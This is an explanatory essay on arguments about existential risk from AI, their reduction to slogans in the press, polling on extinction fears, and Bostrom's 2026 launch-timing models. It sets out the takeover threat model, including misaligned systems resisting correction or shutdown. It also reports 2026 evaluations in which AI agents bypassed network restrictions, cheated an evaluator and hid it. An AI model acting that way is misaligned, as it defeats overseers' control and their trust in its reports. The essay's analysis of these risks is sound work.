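# How arguments about existential risk from AI are received, and how papers are reduced to slogans

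## What are the arguments, and how do they reach the public?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction, or to the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The worry is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review initiated by governments, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Researchers still disagree about how likely this is. They also disagree about how much risk would be worth taking, because the same technology might cure diseases that kill millions every year. The arguments on either side usually hold only under certain assumptions, and most people encounter the arguments in a headline or short video that leaves those assumptions out.

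Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. Bengio and colleagues require it to equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. No single adult matches the specialists in every field, so a system could meet the second definition well before the first. This makes a forecast of "AGI by 2030" hard to judge until the forecaster says which definition is meant.

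Superintelligence is a further stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess.

### The argument for existential risk

Versions differ in detail, but most of them go roughly like this:

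1. Developers build AI systems more capable than people. Human ability is not a natural ceiling. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of Go, where programs went from below the weakest professionals to above the strongest in about a year. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.)
2. The developers cannot reliably specify the goals they want, or verify which goals a system has picked up. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If the broom's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full, a flooded workshop costs it nothing. Training can also teach the wrong lesson: an agent that always finds a coin in the same place may learn to go to the place and ignore the coin. Researchers call a system misaligned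 when its goals conflict with what its developers intended, and alignment is the work of preventing that.
3. A misaligned system has reasons to resist correction. Bostrom's example in 2003 was a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. Judged by that goal, a future in which someone has rewritten the goal is a bad one, and so is a future in which someone has switched the system off. No survival instinct is needed. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal too, so the system has reasons to gather them. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence.
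4. People lose control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that getting it back is extremely costly or impossible.
5. The loss is permanent. Humanity dies out, or survives with no say over its own future.

Each step assumes the earlier ones are true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version is among the best known, made this explicit by adding "if the previous premises hold" to every premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's premises without the "if" and says so in a footnote. The "if" matters because it lets readers multiply the chances they give each step to get the chance of the conclusion. Two people can both find all five steps likely and still differ widely on the conclusion. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 33 per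 cent, while someone who gives each step 95 per cent should give it about 77 per cent.

Thorstad's own objection is to the third step. Money would help most people with many of their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things as well. The argument for catastrophe needs systems that want power enough to accept humanity's disempowerment to get it, and Thorstad finds no good argument for a claim that strong. Thorstad adds that today's language models already show a fair grasp of morality and refuse absurdly literal readings of their instructions. MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without holding the values it describes. Much of the disagreement is about whether good behaviour in training and testing is evidence of what a far more capable system would do given a real chance to take over.

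Others reject the argument at a much earlier step. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of. They expect its largest effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

Events in 2026 made the fourth step more concrete. Between May and July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts, wrote in July that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In September it added that stopping the OpenAI incident gives no assurance about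 more capable systems. This evidence counts against treating control as a solved problem, but it doesn't show that the later steps follow.

People often compress their view of the whole argument into one number, P(doom), which is their probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The number means little without a specific outcome, a deadline and some assumption about what governments and companies do in the meantime. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, sees a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent, but only if there is no aggressive policy response soon. Printing these estimates side by side as "10%" and "90%" hides the fact that they answer different questions.

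### The argument that delay costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the danger from AI against the deaths that already occur from disease, ageing and other causes, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing, then every year of delay means deaths that an earlier start might have prevented, and going without the technology is not safe either.

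The number of deaths prevented depends on whether superintelligence produces the treatments fairly quickly and whether most people receive them. It also depends on whether the system kills people, which is the risk at issue in the argument for existential risk.

A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying advanced AI. The word covers very different proposals, from a few months of extra testing before a release to the ban MIRI wants, which would last at least until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely. An accelerationist is someone who wants AI developed faster. Some people call themselves accelerationists, and others use the word as an accusation. Someone can believe that delay leads to deaths without being an accelerationist, because they may still think the risk is too high.

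How much the deaths matter depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view includes only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In Bostrom's 2026 paper, that means people now alive. The impersonal view also includes people whose existence depends on what we choose.

An invented case shows how the two views can lead to different choices. Suppose everyone now alive has 40 years left, and superintelligence would make it 60. Launching it today carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone. Waiting a century cuts the risk to 1 per cent, but everyone now alive will have died by then. On the person-affecting view, launching today is clearly better, because it gives each person an expected 54 years (90 per cent of 60) instead of 40. Now suppose that, if humanity survives, a thousand people will live in the future for every person alive today. On the impersonal view, waiting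 is clearly better, because it raises the chance that those people will exist by nine percentage points. That adds 90 expected lives for each living person, who loses 14 expected years.

### What the conditions do

A condition is an assumption or limit that a claim depends on. The same invented numbers give a typical conditional claim, whose meaning would change if any part were removed: *if we count only people now alive, and the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is below one in three, then launching it now raises average life expectancy.*

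The highest acceptable risk is 33 per cent if only people now alive are counted. It drops to about 1 per cent if the calculation includes the thousand future people, at 80 years each, and compares launching now with waiting a century. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, an essay from the effective altruism community, finds a gap in the same direction. It concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while actors who value only their own survival should be willing to run larger risks.

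The "below one in three" limit comes from two life expectancies: 40 years without a launch and 60 years if a launch succeeds. Launching beats never launching when (1 − risk) × 60 is more than 40, which means the risk must be below a third. If the new medicine added only four years instead of twenty, the limit would be about 9 per cent, so anyone who quotes the limit is also relying on a guess about medicine.

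"Launching it now" hides a comparison, because the alternative in that sum is never launching at all. Take a risk of 30 per cent, which passes the test. Launching now gives an expected 42 years. But if ten years of safety research would bring the risk down to 5 per cent, waiting gives 57.5, so a pause can win even when only the living count. (Real populations include people who would die during those ten years, and they are the ones the cost-of-delay argument is about.)

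The conclusion is about an average and is not advice, so a reader could accept the whole sentence and still hold that nobody may gamble with everyone's life without asking them.

Authors usually state such limits in a caveat, a sentence that qualifies the work's claims. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judge loss of control "weakly plausible" on current evidence. They then explain that the phrase describes how good the evidence is, "not that the risk is unlikely". Without that caveat, most readers would take "weakly plausible" to mean that the risk is unlikely.

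### From paper to slogan

A retelling is any later version of a claim. Few people read the paper in which an argument first appears, and what reaches them has usually passed through several of these:

| Version | Who writes it | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The researchers | Other specialists, who can check the assumptions |
| Abstract | The researchers | Specialists deciding whether to read on |
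| Post | The researchers, or anyone who has seen the paper | Followers on a forum or social network |
| Newsletter | A commentator | Subscribers who want someone to pick out what matters |
| News story | A reporter | The general public, or people in one trade |
| Headline | Usually an editor | People deciding whether to click |
| Clip | A producer, or a stranger with editing software | Viewers scrolling through a video feed |
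| Machine-written summary | A chatbot or search engine | One person who asked a question |

In practice, an argument may skip some of these stages or return to earlier ones. A newsletter writer may work from a post, a reporter from the newsletter, and a chatbot from all of them without ever retrieving the paper. At large institutions, staff also write press releases for reporters. When the UN panel published its July report, the United Nations (2026) supplied four quotations and offered interviews with panel members. In one quotation, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. A few days later, the trade site eWeek published *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). The headline is fair, but it changes a statement that science cannot rule out catastrophic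 harm into a warning that AI could cause it.

People quoted in a news story have little control over how it is presented. A MIRI speaker once told an audience about being quoted in an article that made fun of illustrating AI stories with pictures of the Terminator, but was itself published with one.

An argument often reaches the public as a slogan, a retelling short enough to repeat from memory, with few or none of the original conditions. Authors write slogans too. *The Problem* predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". It later states, "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The short version keeps the "if" but omits the condition about current methods and the possibility that better methods would change the outcome.

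A retelling can also keep every condition of a claim and still change how people judge it through framing, the choice of what to stress and what to compare a thing with. Critics of AI development have compared it to Russian roulette, while Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering. Even if the risk of death is one in six in both cases, the roulette player can stay healthy by not playing, whereas the patient will soon die without surgery. Accepting either comparison therefore means accepting an assumption about what happens to humanity if it never builds superintelligence.

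## How have the press and the public received the claim that AI could end humanity?

Press interest in the claim has come in bursts, after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and again in the autumn of 2026. Polls since 2023 have found plenty of public worry, though the share of people who say they are worried depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

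### A book, an essay and a talk

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued that catastrophe is the likely default outcome of building a superintelligent system, and that avoiding it would take great care over the system's goals. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. Musk also gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, $1.5 million of which went towards a centre Bostrom directed.

Many commentators then answered a claim that Bostrom had not made. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) complained about op-eds that tried to debunk Gates and Musk by listing the limits of AI at the time. One of them, in Business Insider, offered seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that robots "Will One Day Kill Us All". Those limits did not address Bostrom's argument that safety might be hard enough to need research now, even if the dangerous systems were decades away.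 The forecast in his book was also tentative. It gave human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, with results anywhere from extremely good to human extinction.

Better objections came from people who had read the book closely. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, with no single place to improve it, so one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace examined Bostrom's model, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort put in divided by the difficulty of the work. In this model, if an AI system could do the work itself, effort would rise sharply and progress would speed up. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that extra funding, a stand-in for effort, had sped up other technologies. Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might stop AI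 somewhere near the human level, and noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent. All three objections are about how fast or how far AI can improve, so a reader could accept them and still think a misaligned system would be dangerous.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) retold Bostrom's argument in a form that far more people could follow. It consists of two illustrated posts, the second with an estimated reading time of 78 minutes. Urban drew intelligence as a staircase, with chimpanzees just below people and a superintelligence many steps above, and described a machine that climbs faster the higher it gets. The text often uses "might" and "possible", but the title *Our Immortality or Our Extinction* omits such qualifiers and reduces the range of outcomes in Bostrom's book to two.

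Maciej Ceglowski gave a well-known rebuttal at a web conference in Zagreb in October 2016. The text, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), opens with the physicists of 1945 who checked whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. They could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, and nobody has comparable laws for machine intelligence. Ceglowski then lists six premises that he thinks Bostrom needs:

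1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle copy it.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, including ones far smarter than ours.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. It would want to improve itself, and could do so again and again.

This is a fairer argument than most of the op-eds made, because a listener can see which premise to reject. But Ceglowski also says Bostrom held that an intelligence explosion is "dangerous and inevitable" if the assumptions are true, although Bostrom had written that a slow rise could not be ruled out. The talk's subtitle, *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, is about the believers, and many later critics have focused on them too.

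### The wave of 2023

Before ChatGPT, news coverage of AI was mostly favourable. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 55 per cent of coverage between March and October 2020 presented AI as a tool of social progress, while 33 per cent presented it as a Pandora's box, a technology with runaway or catastrophic effects. Those were the first months of the pandemic, and some of the favourable stories were about AI helping doctors fight the coronavirus.

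By June 2023, *TIME* had "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted. Another headline that year was "Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on press coverage of technology companies, collected these examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The article also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13 per cent were about positive uses of AI. The 55 per cent figure from 2020 suggests a sharp change, but it is for stories rather than headlines, so the size of the change is unclear.

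Editors could see that alarming stories drew readers. A *Guardian* writer said that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its companion piece on the best case. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt also quotes, gives another reason for such coverage: shallow or sensational technology stories cost less to produce.

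### What the news stories were about

The best evidence on the bulk of press coverage, which may differ from the famous covers, is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers 12,385 English-language articles about AI, published in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024, that mention at least one negative effect.

OpenAI's model GPT-4o did the coding. It picked out articles that described effects of AI, summarised the negative ones, and sorted each summary into one of seven risk categories. On 300 summaries that the researchers had sorted by hand, it scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Here are the shares of articles for four of the categories, in per cent:

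| Kind of risk | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, inequality, culture, environment | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

Extinction by a runaway system belongs to a fifth category, safety failures and limitations. The category's share was highest in Israel, at 21.4 per cent, followed by the United States at 20.0 per cent. These figures overstate the coverage of extinction, because the category also includes chatbots with weak guardrails. Most articles about AI's harms were therefore about harms other than extinction, even in the period that people remember for its doomsday headlines. The sample leans towards free news, since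 the researchers could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles on their list, and paywalls blocked many of the others.

Allaham and colleagues also compared 69 American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets devoted a larger share of their articles to misuse than left-leaning ones did (43.1 per cent against 36.2) and a smaller share to jobs, inequality and the environment (25.7 against 36.7). In covering safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as a ChatGPT with no real moral compass, while right-leaning outlets wrote about losing control of civilisation or the annihilation of humankind. This last contrast is based on examples rather than a count, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

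### From lull to alarm in 2026

Then the subject faded. A podcast episode from March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), recalls how more than 30,000 people signed an open letter for a pause and the "godfathers" of AI toured the world with warnings. "And then: we moved on," its description continues, to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. (The description has the signatories demanding a pause on AI development. The letter asked for at least six months, and only for certain large systems.)

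The lull ended within months. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents that summer, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated the chance of extinction at more than one in ten. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on the public's reaction, CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios all reported his estimate.

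The tone of ordinary news reporting also changed. In an Associated Press story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) described the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. By then the politics had become odd, with leaders of the AI companies asking for a slowdown and President Trump resisting one because China might gain an advantage.

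Some headlines from the same weeks overstated what a poll had found. The firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called the risk almost certain, 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. That headline is accurate. Common Dreams, a progressive site, added the three groups together and described their estimates of risk as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Some people who see a moderate risk may be terrified, but the poll question didn't ask about fear.

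### Four ways of dismissing the argument

Ceglowski calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", and Weiss-Blatt complains that the public is getting the science-fiction version of AI. It is hard to dispute that the imagery resembles science fiction, but this is a weak rebuttal, because novelists have also written about real dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Ceglowski seems to have known this, and went on to discuss the argument's premises.

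Others compare the worry to a faith. Weiss-Blatt quotes the milder form of the charge, "I don't think it's a cult, but it's a religion", and the explanation that most religions have ideas about how the world ends and how to prepare for it. The resemblance is real in places, but while it explains why the idea might appeal to people, it has no bearing on whether AI developers can control what they build. The comparison also doesn't fit everyone who issues warnings. Bengio, for example, thought in 2015 that AI might hit a wall, and he now co-chairs the UN panel that says science cannot rule out catastrophe.

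A third response is that AI companies issue these warnings as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. In the Politico poll, 26 per cent took industry leaders' warnings as marketing, while about half thought the leaders meant them. The marketing theory is somewhat plausible when the speaker is a chief executive. It explains much less about warnings from Coxon, who resigned and accused two employers of irresponsibility, or from academics with no product to sell, though a sincere warning can still be wrong.

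The objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms has come mainly from AI ethics researchers, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who raised it against the pause letter in 2023. But extinction did not dominate the news coverage that Allaham and colleagues collected, which suggests it was not crowding out other harms. Karen Hao, a longtime AI journalist, told Weiss-Blatt that the long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones, which makes it hard to treat the two as opposed. Researchers have also tested the distraction claim in an experiment, which is discussed with the evidence on framing.

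### Godfathers, countdowns and killer robots

Journalists and campaigners who want the warning heard often cite the "godfathers", the scientists whose work led to modern AI, and in 2023 many researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. Expert opinion carries some weight because outsiders can't easily judge the technical steps, but anyone can choose experts who support their view. In 2015 *Popular Science* ran the headline "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better" and quoted Bengio among others. Surveys of researchers avoid this selection problem, although the press has misreported some of them too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has rejected confident predictions from either side, telling a reporter that anybody who claims to know what AI will do is wrong.

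Warnings spread further when they include a deadline. Hubinger's one-in-ten estimate would have made a duller story without its ten-year limit. A deadline is also useful because it makes a forecast checkable, but people tend to repeat it without the assumptions behind it.

Film imagery does the most to convey the claim to the public, and probably also does it the most damage. HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, give readers an instant picture of the danger. Brewer and colleagues found that Americans brought up science fiction unprompted when asked for their thoughts about AI. But these films show machines turning on their makers, whereas the AI in the paperclip example is dangerous without any malice. An editor who illustrates the argument with a Terminator therefore also gives critics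 their first objection.

### Is the press hiding a movement?

Weiss-Blatt's main complaint in Freethink is that reporters leave out the movements and donors behind many of the warnings. The two main movements overlap. The rationalists grew up around the forum LessWrong and want to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists want charity to go where it does the most good, and some of them conclude that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending a great deal of money to prevent it. Weiss-Blatt credits three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI, and notes that stories about those organisations seldom mention the donors. The Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for stricter AI laws, received a cryptocurrency donation of more than half a billion dollars in 2021. Weiss-Blatt asks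 reporters to say who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

That is a reasonable request. Readers are told when a drug company funds a scientist for the same reason. The evidence for a blind spot is weaker than the evidence for the money, because Weiss-Blatt relies on a search for in-depth reporting and doesn't count how often stories name the movements. Allaham and colleagues did not code for this either.

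The complaint also has limits as an explanation. Turing, Good and Wiener worried about machines long before anyone called themselves a rationalist, and judging by the readership figures in Weiss-Blatt's own article, newspapers would probably have covered the story without donors' help. Readers can use funding to decide where to look for bias, but not to judge whether the argument fails, and Weiss-Blatt says little about that beyond calling the scenarios "riddled with holes". If reporters adopt the three questions, they should also put them to people who say there is nothing to worry about, some of whom have money in AI.

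One piece of Weiss-Blatt's evidence counts against the marketing theory. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasted in 2024 that the forum's ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. If so, at least some executives who talk about extinction picked up the idea from the movement rather than inventing it to sell software.

### How many people are worried?

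The share of Americans who take seriously the claim that AI could end humanity ranges from 9 per cent in a poll by Rethink Priorities (2023) to 73 per cent in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Several YouGov polls, including *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), fall between the two, as do the Politico poll and a poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument, which Jain presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

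| Date | Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| August 2025 | YouGov | Robots or AI are among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
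| April 2023 | YouGov | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| October 2025 | SmarterArticles, on a Yahoo News/YouGov poll | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| September 2026 | The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
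| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

These figures do not show a steady rise. Three of the four lowest are from before 2026, but so are three of the five highest, and polls from April 2023 alone gave 9, 22, 44 and 46 per cent. Figures are lower when the question sets a deadline or makes people choose from a list, as YouGov did in August 2025, when 55 per cent picked nuclear war. People also agree more readily with "could threaten" than with "will end", and they readily call even remote dangers "somewhat likely". In April 2023, a quarter of Americans said aliens were at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, whereas when people had to pick up to three causes, 2 per cent chose aliens.

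People may answer that they are "concerned" because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if unlikely, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

Smaller changes to the questions made little difference in two YouGov tests. YouGov ran its concern question twice in April 2023. Critics had pointed out that the first version came after a question about the "profound risks" of AI, so the second version moved that question and let people say extinction by AI was impossible. Both times, 46 per cent were concerned. YouGov also tried three descriptions of a six-month pause. Support was 57 per cent when the description gave no arguments, 61 per cent when it gave the supporters' case and 60 per cent when it gave both sides.

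The safest way to judge a trend is to follow one question. When YouGov asked about AI ending humanity, 46 per cent were concerned in April 2023 and 43 per cent that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey with almost the same wording that found 36 per cent, which fits the lull. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44, as YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows. The coverage of annihilation in right-leaning outlets might have suggested the opposite pattern. Trump's dismissal of the danger may be part of the reason, though these polls can't establish that.

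Extinction still ranks below more familiar worries. In an early 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, compared with 41 per cent about the end of the human race. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that concern is rising among the young. Even in September 2026, when alarm was high, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

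Preventing loss of control of AI gets more public support than preventing extinction when people are asked what government should do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, roughly as many as want it to protect workers. However, people can support this without ranking AI above other issues. In Jain's June poll, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues, and exactly a quarter thought extinction likely but still left AI out of their top two. The poll was taken before the September warnings, and voters' views may have changed since.

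Offering a middle option also changes poll results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one, but 37 per cent of Pew's respondents chose the middle answer. The same happens in polls about pausing AI development. Given a choice between pausing and carrying on, 48 per cent of Politico's respondents chose to pause and 31 per cent to carry on. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down.

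## What does Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence argue?

Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is the length and quality of existing people's lives. The paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, contains its two main restrictions. "Existing people" refers to the person-affecting view. "Mundane" means leaving out ideas that most educated people would find outlandish, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. Bostrom works through a series of models under these restrictions, the simplest of which fits on one line.

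### Now or never

Bostrom estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it. The first figure is the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. For the second, he assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, and 1 divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400.

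If a launch carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 per cent.

If success adds just 20 years, the limit falls to 33.3 per cent, as in the earlier example. If each year after the launch is also twice as good as a year now, the two limits rise to 98.6 and 66.7 per cent.

If launching superintelligence carries a 97 per cent risk of death, it still gives people 42 expected years of life instead of 40, but all 42 come from a 3 per cent chance of a very long life. The model shows only that life expectancy goes up, and few patients would agree to an operation with those odds. When a critic on the forum LessWrong read the model as making a 97 per cent risk acceptable, Bostrom replied that saying so would risk being "highly misleading".

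### How long to wait

A launch could also come later, once safety work has made it less dangerous. In Bostrom's waiting model, people die at a yearly rate of m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and shrinks at a continuous rate *k*. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *k* is 0.105. For a launch after *t* years, the expected remaining years of life are

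(1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−k·t)) / m1.

The first term is the time people live while waiting. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years they then get. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k).

If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. Another year of work would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and a launch would have had about a four-in-five chance of saving them. The expected loss from waiting is therefore about equal to the gain. Reaching 18.6 per cent takes 8.1 months from a starting risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years from 50 per cent.

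| Risk removed per year | Launch when risk is at or below | Starting at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | 69.3% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

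The second column comes from the formula, and the waits come from Bostrom's table, with one correction. He prints 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress, but a commenter who programmed the model noticed that the formula gives 31.4.

Waiting is nearly useless when progress is very slow, and the wait is short when progress is very fast, so a long wait makes sense only when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow. Even at the best time, launching is often still very dangerous. At 10 per cent progress, a launch at the best time has an 18.6 per cent chance of killing everyone, whether the starting risk was 20 per cent or 95 per cent.

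A society that reran the model every year would still launch eventually, because the risk keeps falling towards a target that stays at 18.6 per cent. Another commenter had worried that such a society would postpone the launch for ever.

### Discounting, quality of life and caution

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 years with it are worth only about 33. Because the potential gain is so much smaller, the now-or-never limit drops from 97.1 to 44 per cent.

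If safety work achieves nothing, discounting changes the answer in Bostrom's table from "launch asap" to "never" at risks of 50, 80 and 95 per cent. At 1 per cent progress, a starting risk of 50 per cent means waiting 29 years with discounting, instead of launching at once. At 0.1 per cent progress, the wait is 142 years, by which time fewer than 3 per cent of the people in the model would still be alive.

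Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. This is true if safety work goes reasonably well. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year and an initial risk of 50 per cent, discounting lengthens the wait only from 9.4 years to 11.3. But in 11 of the table's 49 cells for a 3 per cent discount rate, the best choice is to wait more than 75 years or never to launch. All 11 assume safety progress of 1 per cent a year or less, and nobody knows how fast safety work will progress.

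A better life after the launch raises the acceptable risk. If it is twice as good as life now, the now-or-never limit at the 3 per cent rate goes back up to 72 per cent. But with 10 per cent safety progress, no future, however good, would justify launching immediately at a risk above 34 per cent, because waiting improves the odds of reaching that future faster than ordinary deaths reduce them.

Bostrom also allows for caution. Few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, which suggests that they value each extra year a little less than the one before. He models this with a curve from health economics and finds somewhat longer waits. At 10 per cent progress and a 50 per cent starting risk, with life after the launch twice as good, the wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. The risk at launch is still 20.6 per cent after the longer wait.

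### Getting to AGI, then pausing

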